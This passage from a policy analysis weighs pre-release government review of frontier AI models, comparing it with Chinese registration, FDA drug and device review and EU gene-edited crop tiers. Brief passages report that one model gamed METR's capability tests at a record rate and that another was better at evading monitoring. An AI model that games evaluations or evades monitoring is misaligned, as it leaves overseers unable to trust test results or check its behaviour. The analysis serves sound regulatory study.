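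The American reviewers may also be losing some independence. The Commerce Department's testing centre, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported on 8 November that the centre's ties to the White House had grown closer and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026), the two designs for an AI regulator that Washington was considering in September would both put industry in charge.

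### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concedes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single step created a licence. But it argues that the government now in effect sets the standard for a new model and decides who gets early access and when the public may have it. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, other developers can hardly treat a request as optional. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that helped to lead the September letter, also calls the June actions a de facto licensing scheme.

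The administration answers that the framework is voluntary and that the order rules out reading section 3 as a licensing power. Sacks accepted that bureaucracies tend to expand and that the review might grow into an "FDA for AI", but he did not believe Trump would allow it.

No known rule forbade OpenAI from launching on 26 June, so strictly speaking it did not need approval. But Anthropic had lost two models from the market two weeks earlier, and after that, a request can delay a launch about as effectively as a prohibition. The case for calling this licensing is weaker because it rests on only two episodes, both from before the framework existed.

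If this is licensing, it lacks most of what makes licensing tolerable to companies. Developers have no published standard to meet, no deadline by which officials must allow a public launch, and no clear route of appeal. Informal decisions can also make one company wait longer than another. In May, when the order seemed dead, Frazier and Rozenshtein similarly argued that abandoning a formal process would leave the government to get access to models through back channels, on terms that officials set case by case.

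The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court. It worries that secret rules would allow favouritism, such as an administration granting one political party early access to a new model before an election and refusing the other.

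### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

A bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would make taking part compulsory. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it as S. 2938 on 29 September 2025. It covers AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over whatever the energy secretary needs for it, which could include code, training data and weights. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its system and would be fined at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

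The bill does not limit how long the department may take to test a model. It does require the programme to start within 90 days of enactment and the secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

Without a time limit, the length of the wait depends on what it means to "participate", which the bill doesn't define. If a developer participates by handing over the materials and cooperating with the tests, it could release a model while testing continued. If it has to wait for the department's formal report, the department could delay a release indefinitely. The bill includes no pass mark and no express power to refuse a model that tests badly. It therefore requires developers to submit to testing, but it creates something like an approval gate only if they must wait for the report.

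The daily fine avoids the main weakness of a fixed penalty, but the minimum is low for a large developer. If a model added more than $365 million a year to a company's profit, the company would still make money after paying the minimum fine, so only a much higher fine would deter it.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill defines deployment to include publishing open weights but not use within the company. It also doesn't settle when a retrained model counts as a new system.

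### Registration in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They require a security assessment and registration for services open to the public in mainland China that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, that includes general-purpose chatbots. A company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public is exempt.

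The company first tests its own service and writes up the results. It submits them to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, along with its test questions, a list of blocked keywords and information about its training data. Provincial officials check the file and try the service, then pass the application to the national office for another review. Approved services go on a public list. A company that builds a product on someone else's registered model can usually follow a simpler local procedure.

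Technical requirements from February 2024 standardize much of the testing. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and its service must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and refuse no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. These tests look mainly for content that the government forbids or considers harmful, and they would reveal little about a model's ability to hack or its tendency to deceive.

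Consultants who prepare the applications commonly quote three to six months for the whole process. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed the first time for unclear reasons and had taken months to pass. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users on 16 March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, 168 days later. Those 168 days overstate the delay caused by the registration rule, because the rule took effect only 16 days before the public release and Baidu may have needed some of the time to improve the product.

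A wait of three to six months for each new model would be longer than most American flagship models stayed current in 2025. Chinese developers avoid repeating the wait because they register a service and can then quickly replace the model behind it. Under the 2024 requirements, a company has to repeat its own security assessment after an important update. A draft from October 2023 would also have made it register again, but the final version dropped that step. The long wait therefore mainly affects new services.

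This also helps explain how the regulator handles so many services. It registered 238 in 2024, about 18 times the number of flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in 2025. Many of the Chinese services were much narrower than a frontier model, and standard tests for forbidden content are easier to repeat than an open-ended search for dangerous abilities. But under this arrangement, an update could make a service far more capable with only the company judging whether it was safe.

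### What reviewers can find in a few weeks

Outside evaluators have usually had less time with a model than the American order allows. The following examples come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which quotes reports by developers and evaluators. The blogger miclchen compiled it with the help of an AI model and spot-checked it. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI models can do without human help, Apollo Research tests models for deception, and SecureBio works on biological risks.

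| Model | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About 1 week |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Less than 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
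| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

The list is not a representative sample, because developers often do not disclose how long evaluators had. But it is consistent with *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which found that outsiders have rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch.

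Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods. None of the evaluations in the table took that long, although METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release. A full 30 days under the American order would meet the European benchmark, so it is fairly generous for a government review of hacking skills alone.

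A week is enough to run tests that already exist. Evaluators can run a model many times in parallel, and if it completes a dangerous task, they know immediately that it has the ability. Developing new tests takes longer. Apollo received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the launch, and had less time than that for testing. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop. With a fixed review window, this review would have ended without an answer.

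More time also lets evaluators fix faulty tests and repeat surprising results, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. This can prevent both false alarms and missed dangers. But they say evaluators also need information about the model and sufficiently deep access to it. Even in a long review, an evaluator who can only send questions and read the answers may miss abilities that training the model further or examining its internals would reveal.

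The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a review can be inconclusive even with good access. OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final model, a version without its usual guardrails, and the model's unedited written reasoning. METR tried to measure how long a software task the model could complete, but the model gamed the tests at the highest rate METR had recorded, according to Enterprise DNA. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and counted that behaviour. With an extra month, METR might have designed tests that were harder to cheat, but running the same tests for longer would not have settled the question.

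A simple calculation gives a sense of what extra days buy when the task is to find a hidden flaw. Suppose reviewers need 20 days on average to find it, and their chance of success is the same on each day that they are still looking. The probability that they find it within *T* days is

1 − *e*^(−*T*/20).

They have a 14% chance of finding the flaw in three days, 33% in eight days, 78% in 30 days and 99% in 90 days. Extending an eight-day review to 30 days adds 45 percentage points, and extending it again to 90 days adds only 21. But for a flaw that takes 200 days to find on average, a 90-day review has only about a 36% chance of success. A larger team could do some of the searching in parallel and make up for a shorter window.

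Someone also has to read the results before the launch. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, recommends that developers disclose how long their safety teams had to consider the findings, and notes that in some past releases those teams had only hours or days. If reviewers spend all 30 days testing, the developer has no time to fix what they find, and must either release a model with a known fault or miss the launch date.

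### Decisions made just before a deadline

Fixed deadlines can also change how officials decide. The best-known evidence comes from the FDA. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA had to decide on 90% of applications within 12 months, or within six months for the most urgent drugs. It would lose money if it missed these targets. In 1997 Congress cut the 12-month deadline to ten months for most drugs.

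In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published a study of these deadlines in the New England Journal of Medicine. They found that the FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in the two months before its deadline as at any other time, according to CTV News. Of the drugs approved in those two months, 14% later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. A drug counted as having such problems if its maker withdrew it or if it received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most severe. One of the drugs approved in those two months was the painkiller Vioxx, which left the market in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

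The FDA disputed the figures. Its own statistics showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved just before the deadline, but the difference was not statistically significant. Janet Woodcock, the head of its drug centre, said the agency would not approve a drug if it wasn't ready and could always refuse one whose safety was in doubt.

Carpenter later admitted some of the mistakes the agency had pointed out, including four or five missing black box warnings, but said that many were also missing from the FDA's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the corrected results, 15% of 88 drugs approved shortly before a deadline had serious safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. The correction reduced the ratio between the two rates from nearly five to three. If the new counts are right, a gap this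 large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

Besides chance, the difficulty of the drugs might explain the result. Reviewers approve straightforward drugs early, so those left when the deadline approaches are more likely to be difficult, and difficult drugs might cause more problems even if nobody hurried. The comparison group weakens this explanation because it also included drugs that the FDA approved after missing the deadline, and these should have been at least as difficult.

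*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up covering a longer period, again found that approvals pile up before deadlines and that these last-minute approvals are linked to more safety problems. Its data on the FDA's advisory committees suggest that rushing does the most harm at the end of a review, when officials should be working out the label and how to manage the drug's risks. The evidence is still observational, since nobody assigned deadlines to drugs at random. The researchers add that the benefits of faster access to medicines could outweigh the harm.

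The FDA's reviewers had ten months and decades of experience with clinical trials, and the deadline still seems to have affected their decisions. An AI authority with 30 days and much newer methods would probably feel more pressure, but the harm would depend on what happens when time runs out. If the model is released automatically, officials don't have to approve a model they haven't finished checking, although the public may wrongly assume they approved it. Automatic release could be acceptable for a model that runs only on the developer's computers, since the authority could order it withdrawn if later tests went badly, but it would be much riskier for open weights. If an unfinished review means refusal, a developer could lose months because the authority was short of staff.

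Officials could also pause the deadline whenever they need more information. EFSA can do this when it reviews GM crops, which is how a six-month limit became a wait of several years.

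## Sorting models into tiers of review

A fixed window gives every model the same few weeks, which is more than a minor model needs and may be too little for a dangerous one. *Tiered review* bases the depth of a review on the risk, size or novelty of the product or its maker. Most products get a light check, so reviewers can spend their time on the few that need closer study. But the authority has to pick those models before it has reviewed them.

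### What tiering saves

Suppose again that an authority receives 24 models a year. Giving each a 90-day review would take 2,160 review days. If four need the full review and the other 20 need only a 5-day check, the total is 4 × 90 + 20 × 5 = 460 review days, or 79% less. The average review falls from 90 days to about 19.

Tiers would also shorten queues. A team that works on one model at a time can supply 365 review days a year, so giving every model a full review would take at least six teams, and six would be busy 99% of the time. With tiers, three teams would be enough, two for full reviews and one for checks. If submissions arrive at random, a model would wait about a day to start a check or about two weeks to start a full review. The checks need their own team because a 5-day check in a shared queue could wait behind several 90-day reviews.

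The saving depends on how many models end up in the top tier. In general the average review takes 5 + 85*p* days, where *p* is the share of models that need the full one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released 13 flagships in 2025, and an authority might well want to examine them all:

| Full reviews out of 24 | Total review days | Average review |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2,160 | 90 days |
| 13 | 1,225 | 51 days |
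| 4 | 460 | 19 days |

The average wait can also be short even when the models people most want wait a long time. A 90-day review takes longer than most flagships stayed current in 2025. If flagships always go to the top tier, tiering shortens their time in the queue but not their review, and most of the benefit goes to smaller models.

### Sorting by size

The computing power used to train a model is a convenient basis for sorting because the developer can calculate it without testing anything. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte introduced as H.R. 9925, combines computing power with company size. The bill doesn't make developers wait for permission before an ordinary release, but an approval gate could use the same thresholds.

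The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. Any company that has trained one, or started to, is a frontier developer. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes two higher tiers, each of which keeps the duties of the tiers below it:

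| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main added duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new frontier model |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, with yearly audits |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Submit to ongoing outside assessment |

A company has to pass both financial thresholds to enter a higher tier. A company that had spent $20 billion but sold almost nothing, perhaps because it kept its models for its own research, would stay in the lowest tier.

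A bigger problem with the threshold for models is that it may miss some that advance the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), many used considerably less, and the figure includes training after the first stage. A reply to that post points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10²⁶.

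Anthropic would almost certainly count as a very large developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold. But the bill ties some duties, including the report that accompanies a release, to individual frontier models. Those duties would not apply to most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026.

Computing power is a poor guide partly because developers keep finding ways to get more out of it, and partly because they use it to improve models in different ways. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and in the reinforcement learning that follows, it learns from rewards for good answers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better than o3 at predicting text after pretraining, yet scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capability tests, against 149 for o3. The bill counts all the operations, not just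 those in pretraining, but it gives each one the same weight regardless of how the developer uses it.

The bill would let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold but not lower it, and would require a review at least every two years. The official would have to take advances in algorithmic efficiency into account, although such advances are a reason to lower the threshold. If these advances cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. Congress would have to pass another law to bring it back under the rules. Smaller companies would, however, know that officials couldn't extend the law to them without Congress.

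Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on statements by co-founder Sam McCandlish. He said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he thinks it trains its models more efficiently. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

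David Sacks objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs could impose costs on smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models use about 100 times as much compute. Kaplan's figures suggest this estimate is too high for most of Anthropic's models. Limiting the rule to large developers, as Anthropic proposes, answers much of the objection about cost, but it would exempt a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply.

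### Sorting by tested capability

An authority could instead sort models by what they can do, as the American cyber benchmark is meant to. A small model with dangerous skills would then get closer review, and a large one without them would be spared it. But someone would have to test every model before assigning it a tier.

In the example of 24 models, the 5-day check could also serve as the sorting test. If sorting instead took 20 business days (four weeks), which the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations, testing all 24 models and then fully reviewing four would take 24 × 28 + 4 × 90 = 1,032 review days, more than twice the original total. The average would be 43 days per model, and approving even a harmless model would take four weeks.

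Developers can do some of the sorting earlier. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to running lighter tests, such as automated ones, at set points during a model's development. They also commit to estimating when they will first have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have built. These estimates could give an authority time to hire reviewers. But a model can still change late in training, so the authority would still need to test the final version.

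Even a good test misclassifies some models. Suppose four of the 24 models are dangerous, and the test catches 90% of dangerous models but also flags 10% of the others. On average, it would send 5.6 models a year to full review and put one dangerous model in the light tier every two and a half years. Reviewing all the models, including the checks on those not sent to full review, would take about 600 review days a year. Lowering the threshold would catch more dangerous models but lead to more unnecessary full reviews.

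To put a model in the light tier, an authority needs evidence that the model can't do something dangerous. Failing a test can provide that evidence, but tests that models still fail are becoming scarce. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that this also threatens companies' safety policies, which justify releases partly by showing an upper limit on a model's risk. When every new model passes a test, the test no longer identifies the dangerous ones, and the authority has to send them all to full review or find a harder test.

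A test can stop separating models into tiers once it becomes too easy for them. On MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the test appeared in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores can't rise much above 93%. A cutoff of 80% would have separated GPT-3 from GPT-4 but put GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 in the top tier together. MMLU does not measure danger, but a test of hacking skill can become too easy in the same way.

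A model's score can also depend on how much computing power the tester lets it use. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some recent models keep improving when they get more computing power for a task than they ever had in training, which makes dangerous abilities much harder to test for. A model might fail a hacking test on a budget of $1,000 and pass it on a budget of $100,000. Reviewers would have to guess what a well-funded attacker would spend, and their guess could decide the model's tier.

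### Sorting by similarity: medical devices

Regulators can avoid measuring a new product's danger from scratch by comparing it with one already on the market. The United States has done this with medical devices since 1976, under section 510(k) of its food and drug law. A company can sell a new device if it convinces the FDA that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a *predicate*, meaning a device already legally marketed. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise different questions about safety or effectiveness. Most applications don't include a clinical trial.

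The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) application within 90 days, excluding time spent waiting for the company. High-risk devices normally need a much deeper review called premarket approval, which the agency aims to complete within 180 days, or 320 if it consults outside experts.

Most devices that need the FDA's permission take the lighter route, called 510(k). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the FDA reviewed 13,199 510(k) applications for low-risk and medium-risk devices from 2003 to 2007 and cleared 90% of them. Over the same period, the FDA reviewed only 217 original applications for premarket approval, the stricter route. Without the lighter route, the agency would have needed far more staff or far more time.

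The weakness of FDA clearance by comparison is that a device cleared this way can become the predicate for the next one, so small differences can add up to a large one that nobody has examined. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg described an extreme case in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2013, tracing the predicates of the ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball and cup, back through 95 devices and more than five decades.

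DePuy, the manufacturer, did not have to test the ASR XL in a clinical trial before selling it in the United States. It recalled the implant in 2010, along with a related one sold outside the country. By then about 93,000 people worldwide had received one or the other. British registry data showed that about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years.

A predicate can also turn out to be unsafe after other devices have relied on it. Heneghan and colleagues reported in 2017 that 61 mesh implants for pelvic organ prolapse traced their clearance back to two older products. The manufacturer of one, the ProteGen sling, had recalled it in 1999. A manufacturer's recall usually does not stop other companies from using the device as a predicate. Kadakia and colleagues found in 2023 that devices whose predicates had undergone the most serious class of recall were about six times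 as likely to undergo one themselves. Some of that difference may exist because certain kinds of device are riskier than others, whatever their predicates.

Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen counted 113 device recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered potentially life-threatening or very serious. The 510(k) route accounted for 71% of the recalled devices and premarket approval for 19%, so the light tier let through dozens of devices with serious faults. But these cases don't show that 510(k) devices are more dangerous on average than those that go through full approval. The GAO's figures suggest that far more than 71% of new devices took the 510(k) route, and therefore that a device with full approval was more likely to be among these recalls, as one would expect if the FDA sends the riskiest devices to full review.

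In 2018 the FDA announced that it wanted companies to use newer predicates, because nearly a fifth of recent clearances relied on one more than ten years old. A newer predicate holds the product to a more modern safety standard, but it doesn't stop drift, because each device is still compared only with a recent one. If every new product may be 2% riskier than its predicate, then after ten steps the latest could be 22% riskier than the first. If every product had to stay within 2% of one that had passed a full review, the added risk would never exceed 2%.

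### "Similarly safe or safer" AI models

The European Commission's code of practice applies the same idea to AI. A developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks, by comparing it with a "safe reference model". The developer then doesn't have to hire independent evaluators for that risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers can also be exempt from publishing summaries of safety reports for such models. The developer makes the comparison itself and doesn't need anyone's permission.

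Three conditions apply to the new model. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the model could cause the harm in question. The model must score no higher than the reference model on suitable quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. It must also have no known differences, for example in its design, tendencies or safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

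The code guards against drift better than American device law does. For a reference model released after the code, the developer must have completed the full risk assessment and sent the results to the EU's AI Office. On a natural reading, a model that was excused from part of the assessment because it resembled another can't serve as the next reference, so the chain of comparisons would stop after one step.

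Any model that reached the market before the code appeared in July 2025 can be a reference even if it never completed the assessment, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. American law made a similar exception for medical devices already on sale in 1976. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, concluded in 2011 that 510(k) clearance could not reliably screen devices for safety, partly because the FDA had never systematically assessed those early devices.

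The code also allows a slow response when a reference model turns out to be unsafe. The developer has six months to find another reference or complete the steps it skipped. Of the ten flagships replaced in 2025, only Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed current for longer. A developer could therefore release a successor before it had to finish assessing the old model, which might still be in wide use.

Similarity is harder to judge for AI models than for hip implants. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. An authority that treated them as equivalent because they performed similarly after pretraining would have missed a gain nearly as large as the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3. Quick benchmarks would probably have detected this gain, but they may not reveal changes in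 behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra, for instance, behaved about as well as its predecessor in most tests but was better at evading monitoring in some.

The benchmark condition also keeps this tier from helping flagship models, which are at the centre of the debate. A flagship normally replaces its predecessor because it scores higher, and a developer can't call it similarly safe if the improvement materially increases the risk. The exemption mostly suits smaller, cheaper models that score lower than one already assessed. There may be many of these, so the tier can still save a lot of work.

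### The EU's two tiers for gene-edited crops

Crop regulation is moving to tiers too. On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted new rules for plants made with *new genomic techniques*, which include gene editing. The rules cover changes made at a chosen place in a plant's own DNA, and genes inserted from plants that breeders could have crossed with it. Most of the GM soybeans and cotton now waiting for import approval are not covered, because they contain genes from unrelated species.

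The European Commission's *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* describes two categories of plants. The law treats Category 1 plants as equivalent to natural or conventionally bred ones. Once an authority verifies that a plant meets the criteria, the plant is exempt from GM law. Its offspring need no further checks, according to ERA Portal Austria (2026), so breeders can use it in one variety after another.

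Category 2 plants have more complex changes and still need a risk assessment, authorisation and labelling. The new law makes this somewhat easier by tailoring the assessment to the plant. Authorities can waive post-approval environmental monitoring, and an authorisation no longer expires after its first renewal.

The boundary between the categories depends mainly on the number and kind of genetic changes. The provisional text set a limit of about 20 changes, according to Managing IP's *EU provisionally approves framework for new genomic technique plants from 2028*. Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides can't qualify for category 1, however few changes they have, as the European Commission explains.

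Counting changes gives breeders a fairly predictable answer, but the count may be a poor measure of risk, as training compute is for AI. The French agency Anses argued in 2023 that the proposed criteria lacked a sound scientific basis, and EFSA defended them the following year. Excluding certain traits solves part of the problem. An AI law could similarly require full review for any model with strong hacking skills, even if its developer used little computing power.

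The new tiers do not shorten any wait yet. The law entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, and the European Commission confirms that the old GM rules cover these plants until then. The Commission plans to adopt rules in early 2028 on what breeders must submit and how authorities will verify category 1 plants. EFSA will finish its guidance only after that, which leaves it a few months at most before the law applies.

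The reform began in July 2018, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made with new methods of mutagenesis fall under GM law. Governments asked for a study in November 2019, and the Commission published it in April 2021. The Commission proposed the new law in July 2023, and the Parliament and member states took almost three years to adopt it. The rules will apply ten years after the ruling and five years after the proposal. A developer that replaced its flagship model as often as Anthropic did in 2025 would release about 28 flagships in those five years. An AI authority would need the power to move the boundaries between tiers in both directions without waiting for a new law.

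## Approving later changes in advance

Under tiered review, a developer must still apply every time it improves a model, even if most applications get only a light check. A *change plan* removes the need for some of those applications. It describes the changes a company expects to make to a product. The authority approves the plan together with the product, and the company can later make those changes without applying again. The FDA accepts such plans for medical devices that use AI.

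### What goes into an FDA plan

A company that retrains the AI in a medical device usually needs the FDA's permission again if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The agency proposed change plans in 2019 as a way to avoid this and authorised the first plans as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave the plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts. The details below come from the December 2024 edition, which has the same structure.

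A plan begins with a description of the modifications. The FDA advises companies to list only a few specific changes they can test. Typical examples are retraining on new data from the same kind of patient, making the software work with another brand of scanner, and improving its results for a subgroup of patients it already covers. The company also states how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will make the changes, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

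The company next sets out a protocol for making, testing and releasing each change, which fixes the tests and pass marks before the update exists. The company has to keep its test data apart from its training data, so that a model can't score well by having seen the answers. It should compare each update with the original device as well as the latest version, because a series of small declines could otherwise go unnoticed. The FDA also asks how the company will inform users, and whether it can return devices to an earlier version if an update goes wrong.

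The last part is an impact assessment, which sets out the benefits and risks of the changes. In a webinar on the guidance, Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale (2025) of the FDA explained that the assessment should compare the unmodified device with versions that each contain one change, then consider how the changes affect one another and what they do together.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and must be satisfied that the device would stay safe and effective after every listed change. If the FDA and the company can't agree on the plan, the FDA may authorise the device without it. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the company can make a listed change and release the update if it passes the agreed tests. The company records the results in its own files and doesn't have to send them to the FDA before the release.

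### What stays outside

A company generally needs a new submission to make a significant change that the plan doesn't list, or to make a listed change without following the protocol. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to check the results against a different reference standard from the one it had promised to use. The different standard alone puts the update outside the plan. Most changes to the plan itself also need a new submission.

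No plan can change a device's intended use, and few can change the conditions or patients the device is for. Departing from a plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", according to the guidance text in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), and the FDA could seize it or seek a court order.

The law also limits drift from one product to the next. A company seeking 510(k) clearance must compare its product with an older device, using the version that existed before any changes under a plan. It can use an updated version only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later submission.

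Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause, without an invasive procedure. The FDA authorised it together with a change plan, and *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under that plan. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it correctly rules out). It also had to do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients, and no patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The update met these conditions, so it did not need a new submission.

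If Fibresolve's maker trained it to detect lung cancer as well, the plan would not cover the new function, however accurate it was. The FDA gives a similar hypothetical of software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. The company retrains the software on the same images to spot collapsed lungs, which it does as accurately as it finds the tubes. The company still needs a new submission, because its plan mentioned only feeding tubes and additional X-ray machines.

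### Few devices have plans

In 2024 the FDA authorised 168 AI-enabled devices, of which 28 (17%) had a change plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. In March 2026 only two of 24 newly cleared devices used a change plan, according to Innolitics' *March 2026* (2026), though a single month is too short to show a decline. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports similar findings by Patryk Dabek and colleagues for 2023 to 2025. They found that most manufacturers did not use plans, and considered this a "missed opportunity" for manufacturers to improve their devices.

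Reviewing each change separately is often slow. The FDA cleared 295 AI-enabled devices in 2025, 24% of them in under 90 days and 22% in more than 200, according to Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review*. If updates take as long as other submissions, a company that retrained its device every 90 days would usually have the next version ready before the FDA had cleared the last one.

Take-up is probably low partly because companies don't know early enough what they will want to change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a 2026 article on European law, points out that a plan helps only with changes a company can anticipate when it applies, and that makers of innovative AI devices often can't predict theirs. A plan also gives reviewers more to question just when a company most wants its first version cleared. Frontier developers would have both problems.

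### More evidence after release

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on devices built with generative AI, such as a chatbot that advises patients. The agency stresses that its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither policy nor draft guidance. Comments closed on 19 October. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

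These devices accept open-ended questions, so nobody can test every conversation in advance. They also change in more ways than older software. A manufacturer may edit the model's instructions or the sources it uses, and the model's supplier may update the model itself. The FDA therefore asks whether it could "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring after release.

Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes three kinds of monitoring in the FDA's paper. A manufacturer could periodically repeat its tests against preset thresholds, have clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and watch for declining performance as the patients, the data or the model change. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options for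 handling changes that range from keeping internal records to getting FDA permission each time, with change plans as one possibility in between.

The FDA also wants to know how a manufacturer should detect changes that its model supplier makes. Suppliers could voluntarily give the agency confidential information, including commitments to announce updates, and manufacturers could cite that information in their applications. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA concedes in its paper that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose".

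Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, strongly favours relying more on monitoring. It argues that a study before release tests one version of a device in one group of patients, whereas monitoring continues as the device changes and can catch failures that nobody predicted. That is true, but monitoring catches these failures only after patients have encountered them. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA will shift far towards monitoring. The agency has suggested before that data gathered after release could fill gaps in the original evidence, but in her experience it has been reluctant to accept such data as a substitute.

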